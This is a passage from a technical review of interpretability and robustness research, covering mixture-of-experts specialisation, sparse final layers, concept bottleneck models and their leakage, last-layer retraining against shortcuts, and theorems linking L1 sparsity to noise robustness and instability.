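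Another option is to have so many experts that each can handle something very narrow. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses 262,144 experts in each layer. The number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts because experts share parts, much as 512 first names and 512 surnames make 262,144 full names. In the chess test, however, the better of two versions of *Monet* scored 0.312 and 0.528, below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that the shared parts prevent the experts from working independently, but they did not test this explanation.

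Very small experts don't necessarily have one meaning either. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave each expert a single neuron, which reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction back. They call such experts "monosemantic by construction". But when they listed the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promotes most strongly, only about 15% of the lists fitted one clear category, and 65% of the experts were moderately polysemantic. Some of the clear ones had the expected effect. Blocking an expert associated with places lowered the probability of place names by 23% on relevant prompts, but blocking one associated with numbers changed almost nothing, because the router rarely chose it for the test prompts.

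### Experts that write to separate coordinates

A mixture-of-experts layer's output can be hard to interpret even if each neuron in its experts has one clear meaning. Suppose a neuron in one expert responds to chemical names and adds (1, 1) to a two-number output, while a neuron in another expert responds to dates and adds (1, −1). The first number in the output then rises for both chemical names and dates.

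Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, prevent this by giving each expert its own part of the output. Every chosen expert reads the whole residual stream, but expert e can write only to a fixed set of coordinates Sₑ (a coordinate is one number in the layer's output):

y at Sₑ = gₑuₑ(x) if the router chooses expert e, and 0 otherwise

where uₑ(x) is the expert's output. In their language models, each layer has 768 experts and 768 coordinates, so each expert writes a single number. The router runs 38 experts per token and the other 730 coordinates stay at zero.

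The first test of the idea used an artificial task in which one of 32 hidden causes produced each example. Standard and wide mixtures made equally accurate predictions, and both routers learned to choose experts according to the cause, but only the wide mixture kept the causes largely separate in its output. This suggests that specialised routing is not enough to make the output readable.

They then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of science and computer code. They measured readability by having a language model describe a coordinate and rate how well the description fitted new passages that strongly activated it. Some descriptions are so vague that they fit almost anything, so the researchers also rated the same passages against another coordinate's description. If r is the rating with the right description and q the rating with the wrong one, the readability score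 is

(r − q)/(1 − q)

| Model | Loss | Readability | Readability after rotation | Readability of sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Standard mixture | 2.22 | 0.268 | 0.289 | not reported |
| Wide experts | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 0.556 |

The fourth column shows the score after a random rotation, which keeps all the information in the output but replaces each coordinate with a mixture of the old ones. Rotation made little or no difference to the scores of the dense model and the standard mixture, so their coordinates were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. It substantially lowered the score for wide experts. Before rotation, their coordinates were about as readable as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's output, but did not require training a second network.

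These results do not contradict those of Herbst and colleagues, who examined neurons inside one expert before its output matrix mixed them. Mankash and colleagues examined the sum of 38 experts' outputs after that mixing. A standard mixture can have clear neurons and an unclear sum, as in the example of chemicals and dates. The standard mixture's output may still contain clear features, since its low score of 0.268 shows only that they don't line up with single coordinates. Why it scored below the dense model even after rotation remains unexplained. In the standard mixture, descriptions fitted their own coordinates slightly better than in the other two models (0.630, against 0.573 for dense and 0.601 for wide experts), but they fitted other coordinates nearly as well (0.495).

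Part of the advantage of wide experts may come from having few active coordinates. A coordinate that is zero on most tokens is easier to describe distinctively than one that is always changing, whether an expert or a dense layer produces it. A dense layer that kept only its 38 largest outputs would be a useful comparison. The readability scores also come from only one trained model of each kind.

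The more readable wide experts had a loss about 0.20 higher than the standard mixture's, though still 0.035 lower than the dense model's. The standard mixture had a third more parameters and used 3% more computation per token, which might account for some of its advantage.

Readable coordinates can also leave much of a prediction unexplained. The model with wide experts gave "degrees" a probability of 71.5% after the words "A right angle is 90". Mankash and colleagues traced four coordinates that supported this answer and had descriptions such as "measurement numbers". Switching off all four reduced the probability only to 67.0%, although this drop was far larger than that from almost any random set of four coordinates in the same layers.

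### Does each expert have one job?

If experts were specialists, people could interpret a model expert by expert without examining individual neurons. Herbst and colleagues argue that this is possible. They collected the passages where an expert had the largest effect on the residual stream and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. The roles were narrower than a subject such as biology. One expert completed chemical names, and another closed brackets in mathematical formatting. A second language model used each description to pick out the expert's passages from a set of 20, usually with an F1 above 0.8. When the researchers wrote new prompts to fit a description, the expert was usually among the eight in its layer that most strongly promoted the expected word.

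Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose a different account, which they call superposed specialisation: each expert serves a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features. One expert, for example, responded to both instructions in the programming language C and the names of herbs and spices.

They give two reasons to expect this. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Training also usually penalises uneven use of the experts, so if a batch is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread the medical tokens over many experts. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens and so probably cover many subjects.

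To test the account, they used sparse autoencoders to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one cluster, while 20 features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Experts were therefore more coherent than chance but far from having one subject. The exact numbers depend on how finely the clusters are divided, and different clusters can have related meanings.

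Lasy and colleagues also question the high scores for one-sentence descriptions. Herbst and colleagues tested each description on ten passages where the expert had an especially strong effect and ten from other experts, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used a harder test, in which the router had chosen the expert in only 15% of the passages and the expert's effect did not have to be strong, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26. On this test, descriptions made by Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, while descriptions that covered up to 45 features scored 0.49 and 0.60. A one-sentence description may therefore capture what an expert does most strongly but miss much of what else it does.

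An expert can serve unrelated features and still have clear neurons, for example if one neuron responds to C instructions and another to spices. By the toy-model argument, this arrangement is even preferable, because features in the same expert interfere only when they occur together. *RouterInterp* is therefore compatible with reduced superposition inside experts, but it undermines the idea that an expert is a natural unit for people to interpret. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) similarly argues that there is no reason to expect routing to match human categories unless training explicitly rewards it.

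The sequence of experts that a token passes through may be more informative than any single expert. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) grouped tokens that shared a top-scoring expert in each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In another model, a colon tended to follow different paths depending on whether it appeared in a time of day, in computer code or before a list.

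With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, and groups this narrow are bound to look fairly coherent. Because the router's scores are Rx, Ye and colleagues could make a more informative comparison by splitting x exactly into a part that affects the scores and a part that does not. They clustered tokens separately by each part across the same layers, and at least 95% of the clusters were interpretable in both cases. But when clusters were based on the part that does not affect the scores, ten tokens from a cluster were nearly always the same token repeated, with an average of 1.1 distinct tokens. Clusters based on the part that affects the scores averaged 4.3 distinct tokens out of ten, grouped by what they did in context. Routing therefore seems to follow meaning, but the meaningful units far outnumber the experts.

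## What is gained by constraining only the final decision?

Constraining only the final decision gives a short list of the features or concepts behind each answer, often with a small loss of accuracy. The rest of the network stays dense, so the features can still be unclear, and a named concept can carry information that its name does not suggest. The list can reveal a shortcut, but removing the shortcut usually takes better data or extra labels.

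### Sparse decision layers

The last layer of an image classifier such as ResNet-50 is linear. It receives 2,048 features from the layers below, and each class's score is a weighted sum of all of them. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that makes about two million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the features of trained networks unchanged and replaced only this layer with a sparse one. They fitted it with the elastic net, which combines an L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights. To predict a single number y, it minimises

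(1/2N)‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ[½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]

Each of the N rows of X holds the features of one training example, β holds the weights, and β₀ is a constant. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the L1 part and the squared part. The squared part keeps the L1 part from choosing arbitrarily among features that carry the same signal. For classification, a suitable loss replaces the squared error.

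Wong and colleagues solved this problem for a range of values of λ and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell more on a set of ten kinds of places, from 83.3% to 77.4%, but rose from 72.7% to 77.1% for a classifier of insulting comments.

Reading only the largest weights of a dense layer is not a good substitute for using a sparse layer. When the researchers kept only the ten largest weights per class in the dense ImageNet layer, accuracy was 58.5%, while the remaining weights alone gave 55.2%. In the sparse layer, the top ten gave 69.8% and the rest only 10.8%. For a classifier of film reviews, the five largest weights of the dense layer were barely better than guessing, but those of the sparse layer gave its full accuracy of 90.4%.

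To test whether sparsity helps people predict the model, Wong and colleagues showed online workers pictures of five randomly chosen features that the final layer used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. The workers then picked which of three photographs the model would consider most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Much of this difference may come from how much of the decision the workers could see, since five features are a sizeable part of the sparse layer's 20 or 30 but a tiny part of the dense layer's 2,048. Both layers drew on the same set of features, although the sparse layer may have selected clearer ones. In another study, workers could identify the visual pattern behind a feature in 20% more cases when the sparse layer used it.

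The short lists also revealed shortcuts. For example, one classifier of toxic comments treated mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as evidence of toxicity, and its developers had trained a second version to remove this bias. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to the second version and found that it treated such mentions as evidence that a comment was harmless. These words made up 43% of those associated with its features for harmless comments. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model with the sparse layer had labelled correctly made it call 74.4% of them harmless. The figure was 62.2% with the original dense layer, so the fault was not confined to the sparse layer.

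In ImageNet classifiers, workers identified chain-link fences as a shortcut for "ballplayer" and water as a shortcut for "snorkel". Adding these patterns to other photographs changed the sparse model's prediction to the corresponding class. Sparsity made the shortcuts visible but did not remove them, because the sparse layer was fitted to the original training data, in which fences do predict ballplayers.

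### Five features per class

Recent classifiers shorten the list much further. *QPM* (2025) introduced a final layer whose weights are all 0 or 1, and *CHiQPM* (2025), an extension, writes its prediction as

y = Wf

where f holds the selected features and W records which of them belong to which class. A class's score is then just the sum of its features. *MonoQPM* (2026), a later version, explains that each class usually has at most five features because psychological research suggests that people can comfortably handle five concepts at once. The total number of features is also smaller than the number of classes, so classes have to share them. If two species of blackbird share four of their five features, the whole difference between their scores comes from the fifth feature of each.

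An optimisation procedure selects a varied set of features and assigns them to classes they correlate with. Further training then adapts the features to their assigned classes, so the constraint on the final layer also changes the layers below it. *QPM* reports higher accuracy when every class has exactly the same number of features than when classes only average that number. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the method to a large pretrained vision model that stays frozen. A final layer of zeros and ones can only add up existing features, so the method first needs a trainable layer that turns the frozen model's features into more suitable ones. In all these models, someone still has to work out what each feature means.

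### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck avoids this task by choosing the meanings in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the prediction into two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g is a deep network that turns an image x into scores ĉ for k named concepts, and f predicts the label from those scores alone. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. Another was to identify 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

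They compared three ways of training the two stages. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels. Sequential training trains g first and then fits f to its predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where the first term is the loss on the label, the second is the loss on the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

On the X-rays, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 3 was 0.42 to 0.44 for the bottleneck models and 0.44 for a standard network, so the bottleneck did not increase the error. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to decide the grade, which probably helped. On birds, the error rate was 17.5% for the standard network, 19.9% for the bottleneck model with joint training, and about 24% for those trained with the other two methods.

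A bottleneck also lets a person correct the model. If a doctor sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change that concept's score, and f will update the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independently trained model did best, because its second stage had learned from true values. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model that gave the concepts too little weight in training. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their results for birds are optimistic, because they assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species have the same attributes.

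Koh and colleagues tested robustness to a shortcut by pasting each bird onto a new background. Each species had its own type of background in training, and they reshuffled these types for the test. All robins might appear against the sky in training, for example, and on grassy plains in the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appears against many types of background in training, whereas each species appears against only one.

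This is a gain in robustness, but the bottleneck models still misclassified nearly half the images. Koh and colleagues stress that the result depends on the concepts and the shift, and that they would not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help. The bottleneck models were also trained on 112 labels per image that the standard network did not receive. On ordinary bird photographs, a network that learned to predict these labels as a side task, without a bottleneck, had the lowest error (16.2%). Testing such a network on the reshuffled backgrounds would show how much of the gain comes from the labels alone.

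### Leakage

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which occurs when a concept's score carries more information than the concept itself. Two X-rays with bone spurs might have scores of 0.7 and 0.9. Both scores indicate a bone spur, but the second stage could learn to treat the higher one as a sign of severe disease for reasons unrelated to bone spurs.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck. The jointly trained models had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The models could only have done better by passing other information through the concept's score. In the bird models, heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour"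 missed the leg, but Margeloiu and colleagues caution that heat maps may not be suited to this purpose.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found that leakage also occurs when the first stage is trained without the final label. They trained a model to recognise whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used only those two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concepts were useless and accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, because the scores varied with the general shape of the digits.

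Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. When those two had the same sign, they determined the label; otherwise, it depended on the third number. A model given the two true concepts had an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because it had encoded information about the third number in the scores for the other two. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem. In a separate test, making the concept scores uncorrelated did not either, since uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other.

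Leakage makes the explanation unfaithful. If the score for "increased tremor" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease, one cannot conclude that tremor itself does.

### Preventing and measuring leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues recommend independent training, in which the second stage learns only from true concepts and so cannot learn what small differences in the scores mean. This can reduce accuracy, as it did with the birds. Another remedy is to round each score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the label. Accuracy was high with graded scores but fell to about 50%, as it should, after rounding. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that on simple data even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the image.

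In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but does not stop the score from containing other information. They penalize any information in a score that is irrelevant to its concept.

Measuring leakage is a way to check whether such remedies work. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposed an information-theoretic measure but validated it mainly on synthetic data. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published measures to four designs. The first, concept-task leakage, is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. The second, inter-concept leakage, is the information that the predictions for two concepts share, minus what the true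 values of those concepts share.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (a vector per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A low leakage score can be misleading. The energy-based model in the last row has almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts do not explain the label. The figures also come from a single training run of each design.

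### When the images change

Some designs allow leakage on purpose because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) kept only a quarter of the bird concepts. A standard bottleneck was then 56.5% accurate, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary network and 74.4% for a concept embedding model. The embedding model represents each concept as a vector, which can also hold image details that no concept covers.

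Those details become harmful when the image is corrupted. After a person corrects every concept, a standard bottleneck gives the same accuracy on noisy and clean images, because each corrected concept is a fixed value. In a concept embedding model, the vectors still contain information from the noisy image, so corrections help much less. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Their own model, MixCEM, limits it by building each concept's vector as

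fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-specific part

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) measures the model's uncertainty. If p is 0.99, H is 0.08 and 92% of the image-specific part remains. If p is 0.5, H is 1 and the vector is reduced to its fixed part. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, MixCEM was 29.7% accurate on the reduced bird task, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Its larger advantage was in how much corrections helped. In Koh and colleagues' background test, it beat the other models when many concepts were missing. With the full list and no corrections, a probabilistic bottleneck did better.

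More recent tests give little reason to expect a bottleneck alone to improve robustness. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) compared three bottleneck models built on CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images with text, with an ordinary linear layer on the same CLIP features. They applied ten kinds of corruption to the images, including noise, blur and dead pixels. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the middle of five strengths for the corrupted images.

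| Final stage | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |
| Concepts from image crops | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |

The ordinary layer was the most accurate in every column. On ImageNet, the bottlenecks started out less accurate but were no more sensitive to corruption, as all four methods lost 22 to 25 percentage points. On birds, the bottlenecks were more sensitive, losing 27 to 41 points while the ordinary layer lost 22.

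The explanations changed even more than the answers. At the greatest strength, the top concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images. Some of these changes may be trivial, since the models chose among thousands of concepts, many of which could be close in meaning. But a user would still see a fluent list of concepts with no warning that the image had distorted it.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured how far each concept's score moved under corruption, removed the least stable concepts and retrained the final layer on clean images. The three models' accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points with ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points with birds. Keeping a random set of the same size never helped, so the gain came from choosing the right concepts, not from having fewer of them. The model with concepts from image crops was still much less accurate on corrupted birds than the ordinary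 layer, even after the largest gain.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to alter pictures, either by shifting the generator's internal code slightly or by switching named attributes on and off. On bird images, the bottleneck model's answer changed more often than a standard classifier's at every strength of alteration, although only one of these differences was statistically significant. On a simpler set of ten classes, neither model's answers changed much. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed about the robustness of bottlenecks because some measured changes in the final answer and others measured changes in the concepts. A bottleneck's answer can be unaffected by changes in irrelevant concepts and still be sensitive to changes in the concepts it uses.

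### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using a library of over 33,000 concepts. Software extracted the concepts from millions of documents and then used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model learns by filling in missing tokens, and its concept module sits between the transformer and the output.

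A token's score is ℓ = h · w, where h is the model's final internal state and w is the token's weight vector. Steerling-8B builds h as a sum of parts, some for known concepts and others for whatever those concepts do not cover. Because the score is linear in h, each part's contribution can be computed exactly, and a user can strengthen or weaken a concept by changing its part. However, the known concepts are not a strict bottleneck, because the other parts also affect the score. A concept's part may also contain information that its name does not suggest, a problem known as leakage.

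Constraining only the final decision seems to reduce a model's ability modestly. Adding concepts caused a small penalty that did not grow across a roughly 1,000-fold range of training compute. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of each prediction. These results are encouraging compared with the weight-sparse language models of Gao and colleagues, which take far more compute to train, but this approach explains much less because the transformer that computes the concepts is as hard to read as any other.

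Other methods put concepts deeper inside the model. *Concept Layers* (2025) projects a trained model's internal state onto directions for named concepts, which it finds by running each concept's name or description through the same model. In its credit approval example, a user can weaken the concept "Politics" before the model continues. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several layers of a text classifier but learns them during training, so people again have to work out what the concepts mean.

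### Retraining only the last layer

Changing the data used to train the final layer can improve robustness more than making the layer sparse or naming its inputs. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, an image dataset in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. A standard ResNet-50 was 73.8% accurate on the worst group of test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background reached 94% on grey, although it scored 38.4% on the worst group of the original images. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final decision.

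Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the trained features, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They call this deep feature reweighting.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Contradictory sentences | words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
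| Toxic comments | mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

These results were close to those of the best method that trains the whole network to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. Average accuracy fell slightly. On Waterbirds, for example, it fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps identify the bird in most of those images.

The new layer has an L1 penalty because the balanced sets are small compared with the number of features, and without a penalty the layer could fit accidental patterns. But the layer avoids the shortcut mainly because the data are balanced. Suppose a cow-and-camel classifier can use only one feature, and that in the training data the ground predicts the label 95% of the time while a slightly unreliable hump detector does so 90% of the time. A sparse layer fitted to these data will choose the ground. In balanced data the ground is right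 only half the time, so a layer with the same constraint will choose the hump detector. Sparsity alone favors whichever feature best predicts the label in the training data, which is also why Wong and colleagues' sparse layers kept the shortcuts they revealed.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the weights that the last layer gives to features, not in the features themselves. This holds for their main benchmarks but not for all their experiments. In one, they used artificial images with a simple digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a retrained last layer could not tell cars from trucks with high accuracy. In another, they measured how often an ImageNet classifier classified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Retraining the last layer on images with altered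 textures raised this from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%, so much of the preference for texture was in the earlier layers.

The method also requires someone to know the shortcut and collect balanced data. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, a later version avoids this by giving more weight to held-out examples that the network gets wrong. Another option is to delete shortcut features by hand, as *Discover-then-Name* (2024) does with a layer that uses five named features per class. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to shortcuts.

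## Is there a mathematical reason to expect sparse models to be robust?

Mathematical results give a reason to expect sparse linear models to tolerate small input disturbances, but no comparable result covers shortcuts or new domains. In those cases, sparsity helps if the constraint removes the unreliable feature but hurts if it removes the reliable one. A separate theorem shows that a single training example can determine which of two similar features a sparse model keeps.

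### The L1 penalty as protection against noise

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The Lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the weights. Let xⱼ be the column of values that feature j takes across the training examples, wⱼ the weight of feature j, and y the column of target values. The errors are r = y − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ.

Suppose the measurements of each feature are slightly wrong, so that the true column is xⱼ + δⱼ. The length of δⱼ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most cⱼ. A cautious designer could choose the weights that give the smallest error under the worst such disturbance:

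min over w of [ max over δ of ‖y − Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ + δⱼ)‖ ]

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that this is the same problem as

min over w of [ ‖y − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ‖ + Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ| ]

If every cⱼ has the same value c, the second term is c times the L1 norm of the weights. The proof has two steps:

1. The disturbance changes the errors from r to r − Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ. The length of a sum is never greater than the sum of the lengths, so the new errors have a length of at most ‖r‖ + Σⱼ cⱼ|wⱼ|.
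2. One disturbance reaches this limit. It sets each δⱼ to −cⱼ · sign(wⱼ) · r/‖r‖, so that every feature pushes the errors further in the direction they already have.

For example, if two training examples have errors of 3 and 4, the error vector has length 5. With weights of 2 and −1 and c = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5. The worst disturbance changes the first feature by −0.3 and −0.4 in the two examples, and the second feature by 0.3 and 0.4. The errors become 3.9 and 5.2, so the error vector has length 6.5, which is the original length plus the penalty.

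The equivalence also explains why the Lasso sets some weights to zero. Xu and colleagues show that a feature gets no weight if some permitted disturbance would make it irrelevant to the prediction, so the Lasso keeps only features that remain useful under the worst permitted noise.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to linear models. It uses the length of the error vector, while the usual Lasso uses the squared length, but the two give the same solutions with a suitable change in penalty strength.

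A more important condition is that the change to each feature has its own limit, independent of changes to the others. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls such disturbances uncoupled. If a single limit instead applies to the sum of all the squared changes, the penalty becomes the Euclidean length of the weights, which shrinks weights but rarely sets any to zero. Robustness therefore leads to a sparse model when the disturbances are uncoupled, but to a dense one when they share this limit.

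Each limit applies to a whole column of training data. With 100 examples and c = 5, every value of a feature could move by 0.5, or a single value could move by 5. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) distinguishes this worst-case approach, which addresses perturbations around the recorded data, from robust statistics, which also addresses gross corruption.

Xu and colleagues extend the result to a kind of distribution shift by showing that the training error plus the penalty corresponds to the worst expected error over a set of distributions. But in every distribution in the set, all the probability lies in small boxes around the training examples. A blurred photograph of a cow on grass might fall inside such a box, but a photograph of one on a beach probably would not.

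### Certified bounds for pruned policies

For deep networks, a related argument limits how far the output can move when the input changes slightly. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, apply it to reinforcement learning. An attacker changes each observation that a policy (the network that chooses the actions) receives by at most ε. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Pedley and colleagues prove that

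value without attack − value under the worst attack ≤ α c L̃ ε

where α depends on the rewards and c on how the policy turns its outputs into actions. For activation functions that never amplify a change, such as the ReLU, L̃ is the product over all layers of

min{ ‖W‖F, √(‖W‖₁‖W‖∞) }

Here ‖W‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights, and ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these, so pruning cannot raise the bound.

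This certifies only an upper limit on the loss. Suppose a layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Its L̃ is 2, and an input change of length 1 moves the output by 1.41. Pruning the weight of −1 leaves x₁ + x₂ and x₁. This improves the certificate by lowering L̃ to 1.73, but it makes the layer more sensitive, since an input change of length 1 can now move the output by as much as 1.62. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that a sharper local version does not always fall under pruning. The title of their paper therefore overstates what the theorem proves.

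The bound can also be too large to be informative. In the experiments, each reward counts 0.99 times as much as one a step earlier, which makes α about 19,800 times the largest possible reward. No attack could reduce a policy's total discounted reward by more than 200 times that largest reward, so the bound is informative only when cL̃ε is below about 0.01.

The theorem has two further limits. It compares fixed weights before and after pruning, so it doesn't cover further training, which can make the remaining weights larger. It also bounds only the difference an attack makes. A policy with every weight at zero has a perfect certificate because it ignores its observations, but it is useless. Pedley and colleagues add a separate term for the performance lost to pruning.

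They tested four pruning methods on three simulated robots, with five training runs each. At the sparsity that gave the best balance between normal and attacked performance, the average reward under attack was 13–37% above the unpruned policy's in 11 of 12 cases. They report that the worst runs confirm the gains, but their figures for those runs exceed the unpruned baseline in only three of the 12 cases. It is unclear whether that baseline is also a worst run. If it is an average, the comparison is biased against pruning.

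### Why sparse models are unstable

Tolerating noise in the features is different from giving similar models when the training data change slightly. Suppose two features, P and Q, are used to predict a label, and all three are either +1 or −1. In 100 training examples, P and Q agree 97 times, P matches the label 90 times, and Q matches it 89 times. A linear model with no constant term, trained to minimize half the mean squared error plus 0.5 times the L1 norm of its weights, gives P a weight of 0.30 and Q a weight of zero.

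If we change the label of one example that P had right and Q had wrong, Q matches 90 labels and P only 89, so Q gets the weight of 0.30 and P gets zero. On a new input where P is +1 and Q is −1, the prediction moves from 0.30 to −0.30. With a penalty of 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights instead, P and Q would start with weights of 0.34 and 0.31, and changing the label would swap them, so the same prediction would move only from 0.04 to −0.04.

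Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this using uniform stability. An algorithm has a stability bound of β if removing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most β. For a penalty on squared weights, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows. For the Lasso, it need not shrink at all:

1. Take any training set and give every feature an exact duplicate.
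2. Add an example with a target of zero, in which all the original features are zero but the duplicates are not.
3. A solution that uses only the originals predicts this example perfectly.
4. Remove the example. Nothing now distinguishes the originals from the duplicates, so moving all the weights to the duplicates is an equally good solution.
5. Test the new solution on the removed example. With a suitable choice of data, its error is as large as the Lasso can ever make on an input with a target of zero.

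Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (2012) extends the result from the Lasso to sparse algorithms in general. This does not contradict their result on noise. A model that uses P and one that uses Q have almost the same worst-case error, so a tiny change in the data can change which one solves the robust problem.

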